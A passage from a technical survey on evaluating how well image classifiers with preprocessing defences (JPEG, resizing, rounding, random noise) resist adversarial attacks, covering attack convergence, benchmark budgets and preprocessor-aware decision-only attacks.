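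Robust accuracy cannot rebound in this way if the attack targets the pipeline itself and the evaluator keeps every image that fools it. Each such image remains a success whatever the attack does next, so robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as the run continues. A rising curve shows that the attack targeted the wrong system or that the evaluator checked only the last image. Running the attack for longer fixes neither problem, and an oblivious attack can reach a steady result that is still weak evidence of the pipeline's robustness.

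### How to check for convergence

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations for at least a few images. The curve should level off, and if it hasn't, the attack needs to run longer. They say gradient attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations for perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, if each step changes a pixel by one brightness level. They also cite a case that took a million iterations. For attacks without gradients, more than 100,000 queries is not unusual.

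A simpler check is to double the number of iterations and see whether the result improves. For minimal-perturbation and decision-only attacks, the evaluator should plot and compare the distance rather than the success rate. In the Boundary Attack example above, doubling the cap from 500 to 1,000 proposals leaves the success rate at the 1.0 threshold at 0%, as if the attack had converged, but the distance falls from 17.1 to 4.9, so the attack was far from converged at 500. For C&W, the evaluator should also vary the number of values of c separately from the number of Adam steps, since too few of either can limit the attack.

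Restarts test whether a plateau is local. Carlini and colleagues report that starting from a random point near the original image can reduce the perturbation by 10%, and that using at least ten starting points has worked well. Against the ensemble diversity defence, simply repeating the Brendel-Bethge attack lowered accuracy from 5% to 0%.

Another check is to remove the limit on perturbation size. A gradient attack should then succeed on every image, because it could in principle turn the image into a picture of something else. Even with an L∞ limit of 0.5, it can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues used this check to spot a faulty evaluation of another defence, which combined many networks using error-correcting codes and reported nearly 40% accuracy at that limit. The check can show that an attack is failing, but not why. In this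 case the cause was numerical instability in the loss computation, not a cap on iterations. After rewriting the loss and strengthening the attack, they reduced accuracy to under 5% at a limit of 0.031, where the original evaluation had reported 57%.

The last step is to keep the best result for each image, both within a run and across attacks. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the final image of a run even if an earlier one was better, so their benchmark records the best one itself. If PGD fails on 20 of 100 images and HopSkipJump fails on a different 30, at least one attack succeeds on every image, so robust accuracy is 0%, not the 20% or 30% measured with either attack alone. Combining attacks works best when they search in different ways. Tramèr and colleagues observe that BIM, PGD and a version of PGD with momentum are so similar that if one fails, the others probably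 will too.

### Benchmarks with a fixed budget

A benchmark that compares many attacks has to cap how long each one runs. Cinà and colleagues set AttackBench's limit at 2,000 passes per image because that gives most attacks 1,000 steps, which earlier work had found enough for convergence.

AttackBench's score compares A, the area under an attack's robustness-perturbation curve, with A*, the area under the combined best curve. Both areas run from ε = 0 to ε₀, the size at which the best curve reaches zero. If ρ(0) is the accuracy without any attack, the score is

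(ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*)

An attack scores 1, or 100%, if it matches the best result on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. Suppose the distances in the first section's table (0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 3.0) were the best any attack found for those five images. The area under their curve is 1.18, ρ(0) is 0.8 and ε₀ is 3.0. If another attack stopped early and its four non-zero distances were each 0.5 too large, its area up to ε₀ would be 1.48 and its score (2.4 − 1.48) / (2.4 − 1.18), or about 75%. At a threshold of 3.0, this attack would fail on only one image, so its success rate would not reflect most of the shortfall.

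The score is relative to the other attacks in the benchmark, which all stopped at the same cap. A score near 100% means no other attack did much better within 2,000 passes. It doesn't show that the attack came close to the true minimum.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues let evaluators choose the cap by offering groups of attacks in three sizes, with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. To build a group, their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack improves the average score most per extra pass. A single run can have at most 1,000 passes. They built the groups using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. Each larger group contains the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue if the result is unclear.

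For the L2 norm, the group's average score on the 13 new models rose from 98.8% with 4,000 passes to 99.6% with 12,000. Of the 8,000 extra passes, 7,000 went to restarts and to runs aimed at particular wrong labels, and 1,000 went to lengthening existing runs. This agrees with the ensemble-diversity case, where new starting points helped after longer runs had stopped helping. But one of the main attacks had already reached the limit of 1,000 passes per run, so the method could not lengthen it.

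Tripling the budget made little difference to robust accuracy at the standard perturbation sizes. The largest fall across all 30 models and the L1, L2 and L∞ norms was 3.2 percentage points, from 35.2% to 32.0% for an ImageNet model under L1. With 12,000 passes, the groups matched or beat AutoAttack at these sizes in 28 of 39 comparisons on the new models. They did worst under L∞, where robust accuracy was on average 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack.

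These changes are much smaller than the fall from 48% to 10% in the ensemble-diversity case, which occurred before any restarts or new attacks. The 30 models were mostly adversarially trained networks, and gradient attacks work well on such networks. Scionis and colleagues warn that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients or contain non-differentiable parts, because all of its attacks rely on gradients. They suggest that evaluators could add gradient-free attacks to the groups, since the method only needs a distance for each image.

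### When a cap is reasonable

Every evaluation has to stop after some number of iterations, and long runs of C&W or the Boundary Attack take a lot of computation. One way to reduce it is to measure how many iterations the attack needs on a few images, then use that number plus some margin for the rest. Another is to continue only with the images on which the attack hasn't yet succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues did this at the end of their attack on ensemble diversity, when only 5% of the images remained.

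A low cap can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong, because more computation can lower the measured curve but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which one model's curve after 4,000 passes lay below another's after 12,000 at every perturbation size. Another 8,000 passes on the weaker model could not have reversed that result.

Some caps reflect a real limit on the attacker, but caps on gradient attacks rarely do, because an attacker with a copy of the system can run them for as long as they like. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which someone could compute 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. An online service, however, can limit the number of queries available to a decision-only attack. The evaluator can then reasonably report robust accuracy at a given perturbation size within, say, 1,000 queries, using attacks that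 do well with so few.

The evaluator should also test the undefended classifier with the same limit, and attribute to the preprocessor only the robustness beyond what that classifier shows. In the CIFAR-10 test by Chen and colleagues, more than half of the images would count as robust at a threshold of 0.5 if a service stopped HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries, but fewer than half would if it allowed 5,000. That network had no preprocessor, so all of the apparent robustness at 1,000 queries came from the limit.

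## What do attacks on the whole pipeline find against fixed transformations?

A fixed transformation always gives the same output for the same image, so an attacker who knows the transformation can run it and see exactly what the classifier will receive. Using this knowledge, researchers found small adversarial perturbations for pipelines with rounding, JPEG compression and median filtering. Some of their attacks had full access to the classifier, while others used only its predicted labels.

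### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with full access to each. They attacked each defence under the conditions its developers had chosen. The table gives accuracy under their attacks and, where their paper reports it, under earlier attacks. The two L2 sizes are root-mean-square (RMS) changes, the square root of the average squared change to a pixel value.

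| Defence | Dataset | Perturbation size | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a generative purifier | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 46% | 9% |
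| Defense-GAN, a generative purifier | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | – | 55% |
| Randomly switching off units in the network | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | – | 0% |
| Detecting unusual inputs by their distance to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | – | 5% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | – | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | 16% | 15% |

The first five alter the input before classification. The last two train the network on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the developers' claims about either one.

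The strongest defences of Guo and colleagues kept accuracy above 60% when the perturbation's norm was 1% of the image's. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result on Inception-v3, which had 78% accuracy on unaltered images. They then used BPDA with the identity function against rounding and JPEG, EOT against cropping, and both together against total variation minimisation and image quilting. They attacked 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target label. Against the strongest defence, every attack produced its target label and accuracy fell to 0%. Athalye and colleagues state that each transformation can be bypassed on its own, but they give no separate figures for rounding or JPEG.

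The paper's table of results gives an RMS change of 0.005 for these perturbations, but its text gives 0.05. The larger figure can't be right. Pixel values are at most 1, so a perturbation with 1% of the image's L2 norm has an RMS of at most 0.01. An RMS of 0.005 is a change of about 1.3 brightness levels per value. This corresponds to an unnormalised L2 norm of about 2.6 for an image of 299 × 299 pixels, the size that Inception-v3 accepts.

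Thermometer encoding, also a fixed transformation, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding's developers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% with their own attack. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth version of the encoding on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 1% at a perturbation size of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Their results already showed a sign of gradient masking, because adversarial examples made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than their attack with full access did. BPDA lowered it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached 47% at the same perturbation size, so adding the encoding had made the result worse. The network had been trained against a weak attack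 and did not learn to resist a stronger one.

An earlier attack had also defeated JPEG by replacing its rounding with a smooth approximation. Räber and colleagues credit this to Shin and Song, who showed that making JPEG differentiable let attackers bypass it entirely.

### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, a defence by Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer brightness levels, and a copy passed through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If the class probabilities for any two versions differ by more than a threshold, the system rejects the image as adversarial. On examples made without regard to the defence, the detector distinguished adversarial images from clean ones with 99.74% accuracy.

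*Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (He, 2018) adapts the C&W attack to each part of the defence and then to the whole. For the median filter, the attack treats the filter as part of the network. For rounding, it computes gradients without the rounding but checks after every step whether the rounded image fools the classifier. It repeats this from several random starting points and keeps the successful image closest to the original. For the full detector, it combines gradients from the unsmoothed and smoothed versions of the image and accepts only images that stay below the rejection threshold.

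The table gives the mean L2 distance over up to 100 images per dataset. In every case the attack succeeded on all of them.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter did not improve robustness, and a larger filter reduced it. With a 5 × 5 pixel filter on MNIST, the mean distance fell to 0.612, less than half its value without a defence.

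Rounding did increase the distance. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so most pixels must change by about 0.5 before one-bit rounding gives a different result. The distance of 4.76 for the full detector is an RMS change of 17% of the brightness range, which most people would notice, although he calls it "still very small". On CIFAR-10, the distance of 0.601 is an RMS change of less than three brightness levels per value.

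The CIFAR-10 column also shows that the attack on rounding alone did not get close to the minimal perturbation. The full detector includes the rounding, and an image that passes it must produce similar probabilities with and without rounding, so it will usually fool a pipeline that only rounds. The true distance for rounding alone is therefore unlikely to be much above the full detector's 0.601, yet the attack on rounding reported 0.945. That attack computed its gradients without the preprocessor. It checked the real pipeline after each step, which made its successes valid but did not bring them close to minimal.

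### A one-step test in which JPEG did best

In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) compared six defences that write an image as a sum of simple patterns and remove or shrink some of them. One was JPEG compression, which describes each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, removing many of the finest ones. The other five were a low-pass filter, two versions of principal component analysis, and two methods based on wavelets, which are short, localised waves.

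The tests used Inception-v3 and 1,000 images. JPEG at quality 23 reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.6% to 88.3%. Soft-thresholding, a wavelet method, reduced it the least of the six defences, to 91.1%. JPEG was the most successful defence in both tests where the attacker knew the preprocessor.

One of these attacks was BPDA. The other, the filtered gradient attack, passes the gradient through the same kind of filter as the defence, so that the perturbation contains only patterns the defence keeps. If the columns of a matrix D are those patterns, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the filtered gradient is

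D Dᵀ ∇L

This is a sensible way to avoid making changes that the preprocessor will remove. But Shaham and colleagues took only one step with each attack, as in FGSM. BPDA depends on many iterations, and a single step can fail because its one gradient was poor. They did run C&W, but only for an attacker who didn't know about the defence. Their finding that JPEG did best therefore applies to weak attacks, and is little evidence of how many images would still be classified correctly after an iterative attack.

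### How preprocessing misleads a decision-only attack

An attacker who sees only labels doesn't need gradients from the preprocessor, but the preprocessor can still hinder the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to invariance, meaning that the preprocessor maps many different inputs to the same output. If it turns several of the attack's queries into the same image, the extra queries give the attacker no new information.

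Even 8-bit rounding can erase most of a short HopSkipJump probe. Rounding to 4 bits puts the levels 17 times as far apart, so every probe may return the same label, which would leave the attack with no basis for choosing a direction.

Resizing wastes part of the perturbation in a different way. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Shrinking an image from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 pixels this way keeps fewer than 5%. HopSkipJump searches in random directions that cover the whole image, so its perturbation includes changes to pixels the classifier never receives. These changes don't affect the label, but they still add to the distance from the original image.

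Sitawarin and colleagues devised two attacks that use knowledge of the preprocessor to avoid this waste. Both can be built on existing decision-only attacks.

### The bypassing attack

The bypassing attack works for cropping and resizing. It first applies the preprocessor t to the original image x, giving the small image t(x) that the classifier would receive, and then runs an ordinary decision-only attack on t(x). Because the system accepts inputs of any size and leaves images that are already the right size unchanged, the attack can search as if there were no preprocessor.

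The result is a small adversarial image, which we can call s. The attacker still needs a full-size image that shrinks to s and is as close as possible to the original:

minimise ‖z − x‖₂² subject to t(z) = s

For cropping, the answer is to put the original border back around s. For resizing, each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels, so t is multiplication by a matrix M. Write z = x + δ. The condition M(x + δ) = s then becomes

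Mδ = s − Mx

There are fewer equations than unknowns, so many perturbations δ satisfy this. The shortest comes from the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse of M, written M⁺:

z = x + M⁺(s − Mx)

When no output pixel is redundant, M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹. This recovery step needs no queries.

For example, suppose a preprocessor shrinks the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) used earlier to a single pixel by averaging its values, and the classifier's score for that pixel is 7 times its value minus 3. The single pixel starts at 0.5 and the label changes when it drops to 3/7, or about 0.429, so the attack on the small image finds a change of −0.071. Here M is the row (½, ½) and M⁺ is the column (1, 1), so the recovery step lowers both original pixels by 0.071. The full-size distance is 0.101, the smallest that changes the label.

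If the preprocessor had kept only the first pixel, M⁺ would have put the whole change there and left the second unchanged, so the distance would have been the same before and after recovery. With averaging, the same change to the output needs a longer perturbation, because it has to be spread over several pixels. If four pixels have equal weight, the perturbation is twice as long as the change to the output.

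### The biased-gradient attack

The bypassing attack assumes that applying the preprocessor twice has the same effect as applying it once, and that the preprocessor's output can vary continuously. Rounding and JPEG compression don't meet the second condition. For these, the biased-gradient attack works on the full image and changes how HopSkipJump or QEBA uses its probes.

In HopSkipJump's estimate of the normal, the new attack replaces each random direction u_b with the change that survives preprocessing, scaled to length 1:

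u′_b = (t(x + αu_b) − t(x)) / ‖t(x + αu_b) − t(x)‖₂

Here x is the current image and α is the length of the probe. The attacker can compute this because they know t. Li and colleagues used a similar correction for 8-bit rounding. The estimate is biased because the directions that survive aren't evenly spread. This bias helps, since only those directions can affect the label.

The estimate gives a direction in which to change the preprocessed image. The attack converts this into a change to the original image by backpropagating it through a differentiable approximation of t. This step uses the preprocessor's gradients, but the attack never uses the classifier's.

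When the search ends with a preprocessed adversarial image s, the attack looks for an input z by minimising

‖z − x₀‖₂² + λ‖t(z) − s‖₂²

where x₀ is the original image. A larger λ pulls t(z) closer to s at the cost of more distance. The attack searches for the smallest λ at which the pipeline still misclassifies z, using up to ten values and one query for each. This resembles C&W's search for c, and the attack also borrows C&W's change of variables to keep pixel values valid. The second term doesn't have to reach zero, because a wrong label is all the attacker needs.

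### Distances with and without knowledge of the preprocessor

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a small ResNet classifier, on 1,000 random ImageNet test images, allowing each attack 5,000 queries per image. They tried several settings for each attack and reported the best. The table gives the mean L2 distance for untargeted HopSkipJump, measured on the image as submitted. The "aware" column uses the bypassing attack for cropping and resizing, and the biased-gradient attack for the rest. SNS is an earlier attack designed for resizing, which they adapted to the other preprocessors.

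| Preprocessor | Unaware | SNS | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 7.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
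| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Under the aware attack, 4-bit rounding and JPEG at quality 60 do not make the classifier any harder to fool, although each appears to make it more than twice as hard to fool under the unaware attack. The aware attack still needs a larger perturbation to fool the classifier with bilinear resizing than without it, partly because resizing averages neighbouring pixels.

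The figures for resizing are consistent with the explanation that the attack adds to the distance by perturbing pixels that resizing discards. If a perturbation is spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 image, its Euclidean length is 1024/224, or about 4.6, times that of the part that survives resizing. The measured distance rose from 3.6 to 16.5, also a factor of about 4.6. For a 512 × 512 image, the expected factor is 2.3, and the distance rose from 3.6 to 8.1. Restoring the discarded pixels to their original values would therefore have removed most of the excess distance without any extra queries.

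Other attacks and classifiers gave similar results. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the aware version reduced the Boundary Attack's distance from 21.2 to 4.7 and Sign-OPT's from 24.8 to 5.8. The weakest aware attack in this test did better than the strongest unaware one, so knowing the preprocessor mattered more than the choice of algorithm. In targeted QEBA attacks on an EfficientNetV2 classifier behind nearest-neighbour resizing, awareness reduced the distance from 134.2 to 32.3. For DeiT3, a transformer-based classifier, behind JPEG at quality 60, it reduced the distance from 95.9 to 48.1.

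An attacker who doesn't know which preprocessor is in use can test a guess by submitting pairs of images that the guessed preprocessor would make identical. This took about 50 queries for common resizing operations on public models.

### Settings matter even when the attack knows the defence

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, one preprocessor can make existing attacks up to seven times less effective. This is based on HopSkipJump with default settings, where the distance is 28.5 with nearest-neighbour resizing and 3.7 for the bare classifier. Tuning the attack reduces 28.5 to 16.5, which brings the ratio closer to 4.6. Giving the attack knowledge of the preprocessor removes most of the remaining difference.

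Tuning made a much larger difference for JPEG. At quality 60, the biased-gradient attack with default settings found a mean distance of 22.2, and with the best settings it found 1.5. The researchers changed a single parameter, γ, which they describe as the size of the update step. The default is 10, and these are the results for JPEG at quality 60:

| γ | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
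| 100 | 27.5 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 21.3 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

With the default settings, even a preprocessor-aware attack needs six times the undefended distance, so an evaluator would probably report JPEG as a strong defence. Both distances are still falling in the last row, so a larger γ might have reduced either one further. But for nearest-neighbour resizing, γ = 1,000,000 made the unaware attack worse, so the improvement doesn't continue indefinitely.

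### Why are some distances below the undefended one?

The preprocessor-aware attack found adversarial examples at a distance of 3.1 with 4-bit rounding and 1.5 with JPEG at quality 60, compared with 3.6 for the classifier alone. These preprocessors may make the classifier easier to fool, but the smaller distances could also have several other causes.

The figure of 3.6 is the mean distance HopSkipJump had reached after 5,000 queries, not the bare classifier's true minimum. The attack on ResNet-18 had probably not converged, since HopSkipJump was still far from converged at that point in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test. The biased-gradient attack also ends with a separate optimisation that shortens the perturbation, a step missing from the attack on the bare classifier. Some of the difference may therefore come from the attacks.

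Rounding can also enlarge small changes to the input. With 16 levels, a pixel value just below a rounding edge needs only a tiny increase to change by a full level, or 0.067, at the classifier's input. An attack that takes these edges into account can target the pixels closest to them, which is also why rounding to tenths made the two-pixel classifier easier to fool.

Another possibility is that compression moves images closer to the decision boundary even before an attack, because it removes detail that the classifier uses. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They mapped the classifier's labels around individual images and found that compression shrank the region with the correct label. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, FGSM reduced accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary images and to 8.5% on images first compressed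 with JPEG.

In this test, the attacker changes the image after compression, so JPEG cannot remove the perturbation. An attacker who submits images to a pipeline must make changes that survive the preprocessing, so the lower accuracy doesn't carry over directly to that case. Some of the drop may also come from errors that compression causes without any attack.

Evans and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, but it doesn't support their conclusion. They start from a limit on how quickly the classifier's output can change and derive a maximum distance to the boundary. But such a limit gives a minimum distance, because when the output changes slowly, changing the label takes a perturbation of at least a certain size. The evidence for smaller margins therefore comes from their experiments.

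The unaware and aware distances in each row of the HopSkipJump table are directly comparable because both attacks target the same pipeline at the same image size. But the aware distances of 3.1 and 1.5 and the bare classifier's 3.6 are all upper bounds, so they can't show which system has the smaller true distance. Running a stronger attack with full access on both systems would help settle this.

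Comparing rows for different image sizes is harder still. A 1024 × 1024 image has about 21 times as many values as a 224 × 224 one, so the same L2 norm means a smaller change to each value. The unaware attack's distance of 16.5 on the large image and the distance of 3.6 on the small one both correspond to an RMS change of about 2.4 brightness levels. By that measure, resizing didn't make the unaware attack worse, though the attack still missed a perturbation with less than a quarter of the L2 norm.

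### Learned compressors and chains of preprocessors

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested neural networks that compress or clean images. The table gives the mean distance for untargeted HopSkipJump against eight versions of two families of learned compressors, and against SwinIR, a network that removes noise.

| Preprocessor | Unaware | SNS | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, level 8 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 15.8 |
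| Hyperprior, level 6 | 28.7 | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| Factorised, level 8 | 24.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 |
| Factorised, level 6 | 26.9 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Attention, level 6 | 25.7 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| Attention, level 4 | 31.3 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| Anchor, level 6 | 27.3 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Anchor, level 4 | 32.7 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| SwinIR | 24.4 | 55.0 | 10.5 |

The aware attack found much shorter perturbations than the unaware one in every row, but they were still longer than those for JPEG. That may reflect real robustness or a weaker attack. The biased-gradient method works best when applying the preprocessor a second time changes nothing, which isn't true of these networks. The researchers also tried only three values of λ instead of ten, to save computation. In targeted QEBA attacks on the two compressors in the paper's main comparison, the aware version did only slightly better than the unaware one, with 75.8 against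 78.6 for one compressor and 77.9 against 86.9 for the other.

According to the paper, distances should not be compared between these networks, because the compressors took images of 256 × 256 pixels and SwinIR took images of 128 × 128. The row for the attention model at level 6 is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 33.8, 14.3 and 12.6, which would put the aware attack ahead of SNS instead of behind it.

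Real systems often apply several transformations in a row. If an attacker can bypass all of them, as with resizing followed by cropping, they can undo them one at a time in reverse order. Otherwise the biased-gradient attack treats the chain as a single preprocessor. These are the mean distances for targeted QEBA:

| Chain | Unaware | SNS | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, round to 8 bits | 122.4 | 144.9 | 97.9 |
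| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG at quality 60 | 283.1 | 237.5 | 153.7 |
| Resize 512 to 224, round to 6 bits | 89.8 | 90.9 | 49.0 |

The improvement is smaller than for resizing alone, where accounting for the resizing cut QEBA's distance from 90.5 to 19.4. Chains of transformations may be harder to attack, or the biased-gradient attack may be less effective against them than the bypassing attack is against resizing.

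### An attack can converge on the wrong answer

More queries don't make up for ignoring the preprocessor. Sitawarin and colleagues ran targeted QEBA with between 500 and 50,000 queries per image, against models that preprocessed inputs with nearest-neighbour resizing or JPEG compression at quality 60. The distance from the original image levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored the preprocessor never got as close as the one that accounted for it.

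With resizing, the unaware attack's distance was 4.5 to 4.8 times the aware attack's at every number of queries. Labels don't depend on pixels that the preprocessor discards, so the unaware attack can't learn from labels to avoid changing those pixels. With JPEG, the ratio grew from 1.1 at 500 queries to 2.5 beyond 10,000. An evaluator who compared the two attacks only at 500 queries would have concluded that knowing about JPEG hardly matters.

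The unaware attack would therefore pass a convergence check at 20,000 queries, even though its distance for resizing was several times larger than necessary. An attack that uses the preprocessor would reveal the problem.

The evaluator can also check the distance quickly, without a new attack, by restoring some pixels of the finished adversarial image to their original values. If the label stays wrong, the distance was too large. This check would expose the problem with cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing at once, but it would be less useful for JPEG, which mixes all the pixels in a block.

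### Recent work on systems that process images as a matter of course

Recent studies have begun to measure how routine image processing affects black-box attacks. A face recognition system, for example, must first find the face and crop it out. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and Joseph (2025) tested existing attacks against systems with different preprocessing. The choice of face detector reduced the attacks' success rate by up to 78%, while the interpolation method used in resizing made little difference.

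Even attackers with full access to the recognition model were less successful because the perturbation also affected the face detector. Croft and colleagues then transformed the input during the attack so that the perturbation depended less on any one preprocessor. This made the perturbation up to 27% more effective on other systems. The approach suits attackers who can't find out which preprocessor is in use, but an evaluator who has the pipeline can use the real preprocessor in the attack.

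Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested whether adversarial images survive JPEG compression on upload. The attacks used the classifier's scores to try to make ResNet152V2 label cats as dogs, and did not take compression into account. An image counted as surviving if it lost less than 0.05 of its confidence in the wrong label. Only 2.00% of images from SimBA survived, compared with 15.33% from Square Attack, which changes large squares of the image, and 18.67% from their own attack, ECLIPSE, which blurs its estimated gradients. They think Square Attack and ECLIPSE did better because their perturbations are coarser.

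The result for SimBA contrasts with that of Juraev and colleagues, who found that preprocessing barely reduced the attack's success. The two studies count success differently, and a targeted attack that stops as soon as the wrong label becomes likely leaves only a small margin of confidence in that label. All four attacks in the test by Panebianco and colleagues were oblivious, so the low survival rates measure how often compression stops an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. ECLIPSE uses blurring to favour changes that JPEG tends to keep, which is similar to the filtered gradient attack, but ECLIPSE doesn't use the actual compression in its search.

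Attacks on commercial services also test the whole pipeline, because every query passes through whatever processing the service applies. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* includes such services in its experiments and reports higher success rates than earlier decision-only attacks, especially with few queries. Its attack chooses a starting direction from the mix of coarse and fine patterns in the original image, without using any queries. A successful attack on a service shows that the whole system can be fooled within the allowed perturbation, but a failed one is harder to interpret, because it may have used much of the allowed perturbation or many of its queries to overcome preprocessing that the attacker had not identified.

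## What changes when the preprocessing is random?

When the preprocessing is random, the same image can get different labels, so a single label no longer shows which side of the decision boundary the image is on. Attacks that rely on single labels can fail as a result. The evaluator also has to decide how often the label must be wrong before an attack counts as successful.

### When has an attack succeeded?

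The two-pixel classifier used earlier labels the image correctly when its score, 3a + 4b − 3, is positive. The original image (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5. Suppose a preprocessor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel. The score then varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table shows how often the label is wrong as the image moves towards the nearest point on the boundary.

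| Distance from the original | Average score | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 | −0.25 | 84% |
| 0.182 | −0.41 | 95% |

If one wrong label is enough, the adversarial distance is zero, because the pipeline sometimes mislabels the unaltered image. If the label must be wrong at least half the time, the distance is 0.1, the same as without noise. If it must be wrong 95% of the time, the distance is 0.182. An adversarial distance for a random pipeline therefore means little unless the evaluator also states how often the label must be wrong.

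One solution is to define success by the pipeline's average behaviour. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which studies a random purifier, averages the classifier's logits over all possible draws of the preprocessor and takes the class with the highest average. It argues that attackers must average enough draws to estimate this label accurately before they claim success, and notes that evaluations typically use 10 to 30 at most. Another option is a majority vote, which Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) took over 500 draws in the main experiments of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. The two rules can disagree. If the right label's logit leads by 1 in two draws and trails by 3 in another, that label wins the vote but loses on average.

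A deployed system may use only one random draw each time an image is submitted. An attacker who can resubmit an image then doesn't need it to be mislabelled on most draws. If the pipeline mislabels the image 30% of the time, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one wrong label. The evaluator should therefore also state how many attempts the attacker gets.

### How misleading labels derail an attack

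The Boundary Attack keeps any image that is closer to the original and gets a wrong label. Suppose its proposals have reached a region where the pipeline is wrong only 5% of the time. After 100 proposals, the attack has almost certainly accepted at least one. It now holds an image that the pipeline usually classifies correctly, and it never tests that image again. Another chance error can move it even closer to the original. The attack may therefore report a distance that is too small, which cannot happen with a deterministic pipeline.

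A single noisy query can make binary search miss the boundary. Suppose HopSkipJump searches the line from (0.5, 0.2) to the original image with the noisy preprocessor in place. The boundary, where the average score is zero, is at (0.5, 0.375). The first midpoint is (0.5, 0.35), where the label is right 34% of the time. When it is, the search discards everything above 0.35, including the boundary. It then ends at least 0.15 from the original image instead of 0.125, however many queries it makes afterwards.

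*PopSkipJump* measured this effect on an MNIST network whose label switched to a random other class in 5% or 10% of queries. The table gives the median distance over 500 images. Each distance is measured from the original image, along the line to the attack's final image, up to the point where the right and wrong labels are equally likely, so a label that switched by chance can't make the distance look too small.

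| Labels switched | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, 3 queries per point | Boundary Attack | Boundary Attack, 3 queries per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 2.16 | 0.75 | 15.58 | 15.60 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 1.32 | 15.84 | 15.90 |

The paper also prints some of these results on a scale about 100 times smaller, so only comparisons within the table are reliable. When one label in 20 was switched, HopSkipJump's distance more than tripled and the Boundary Attack's became 34 times larger.

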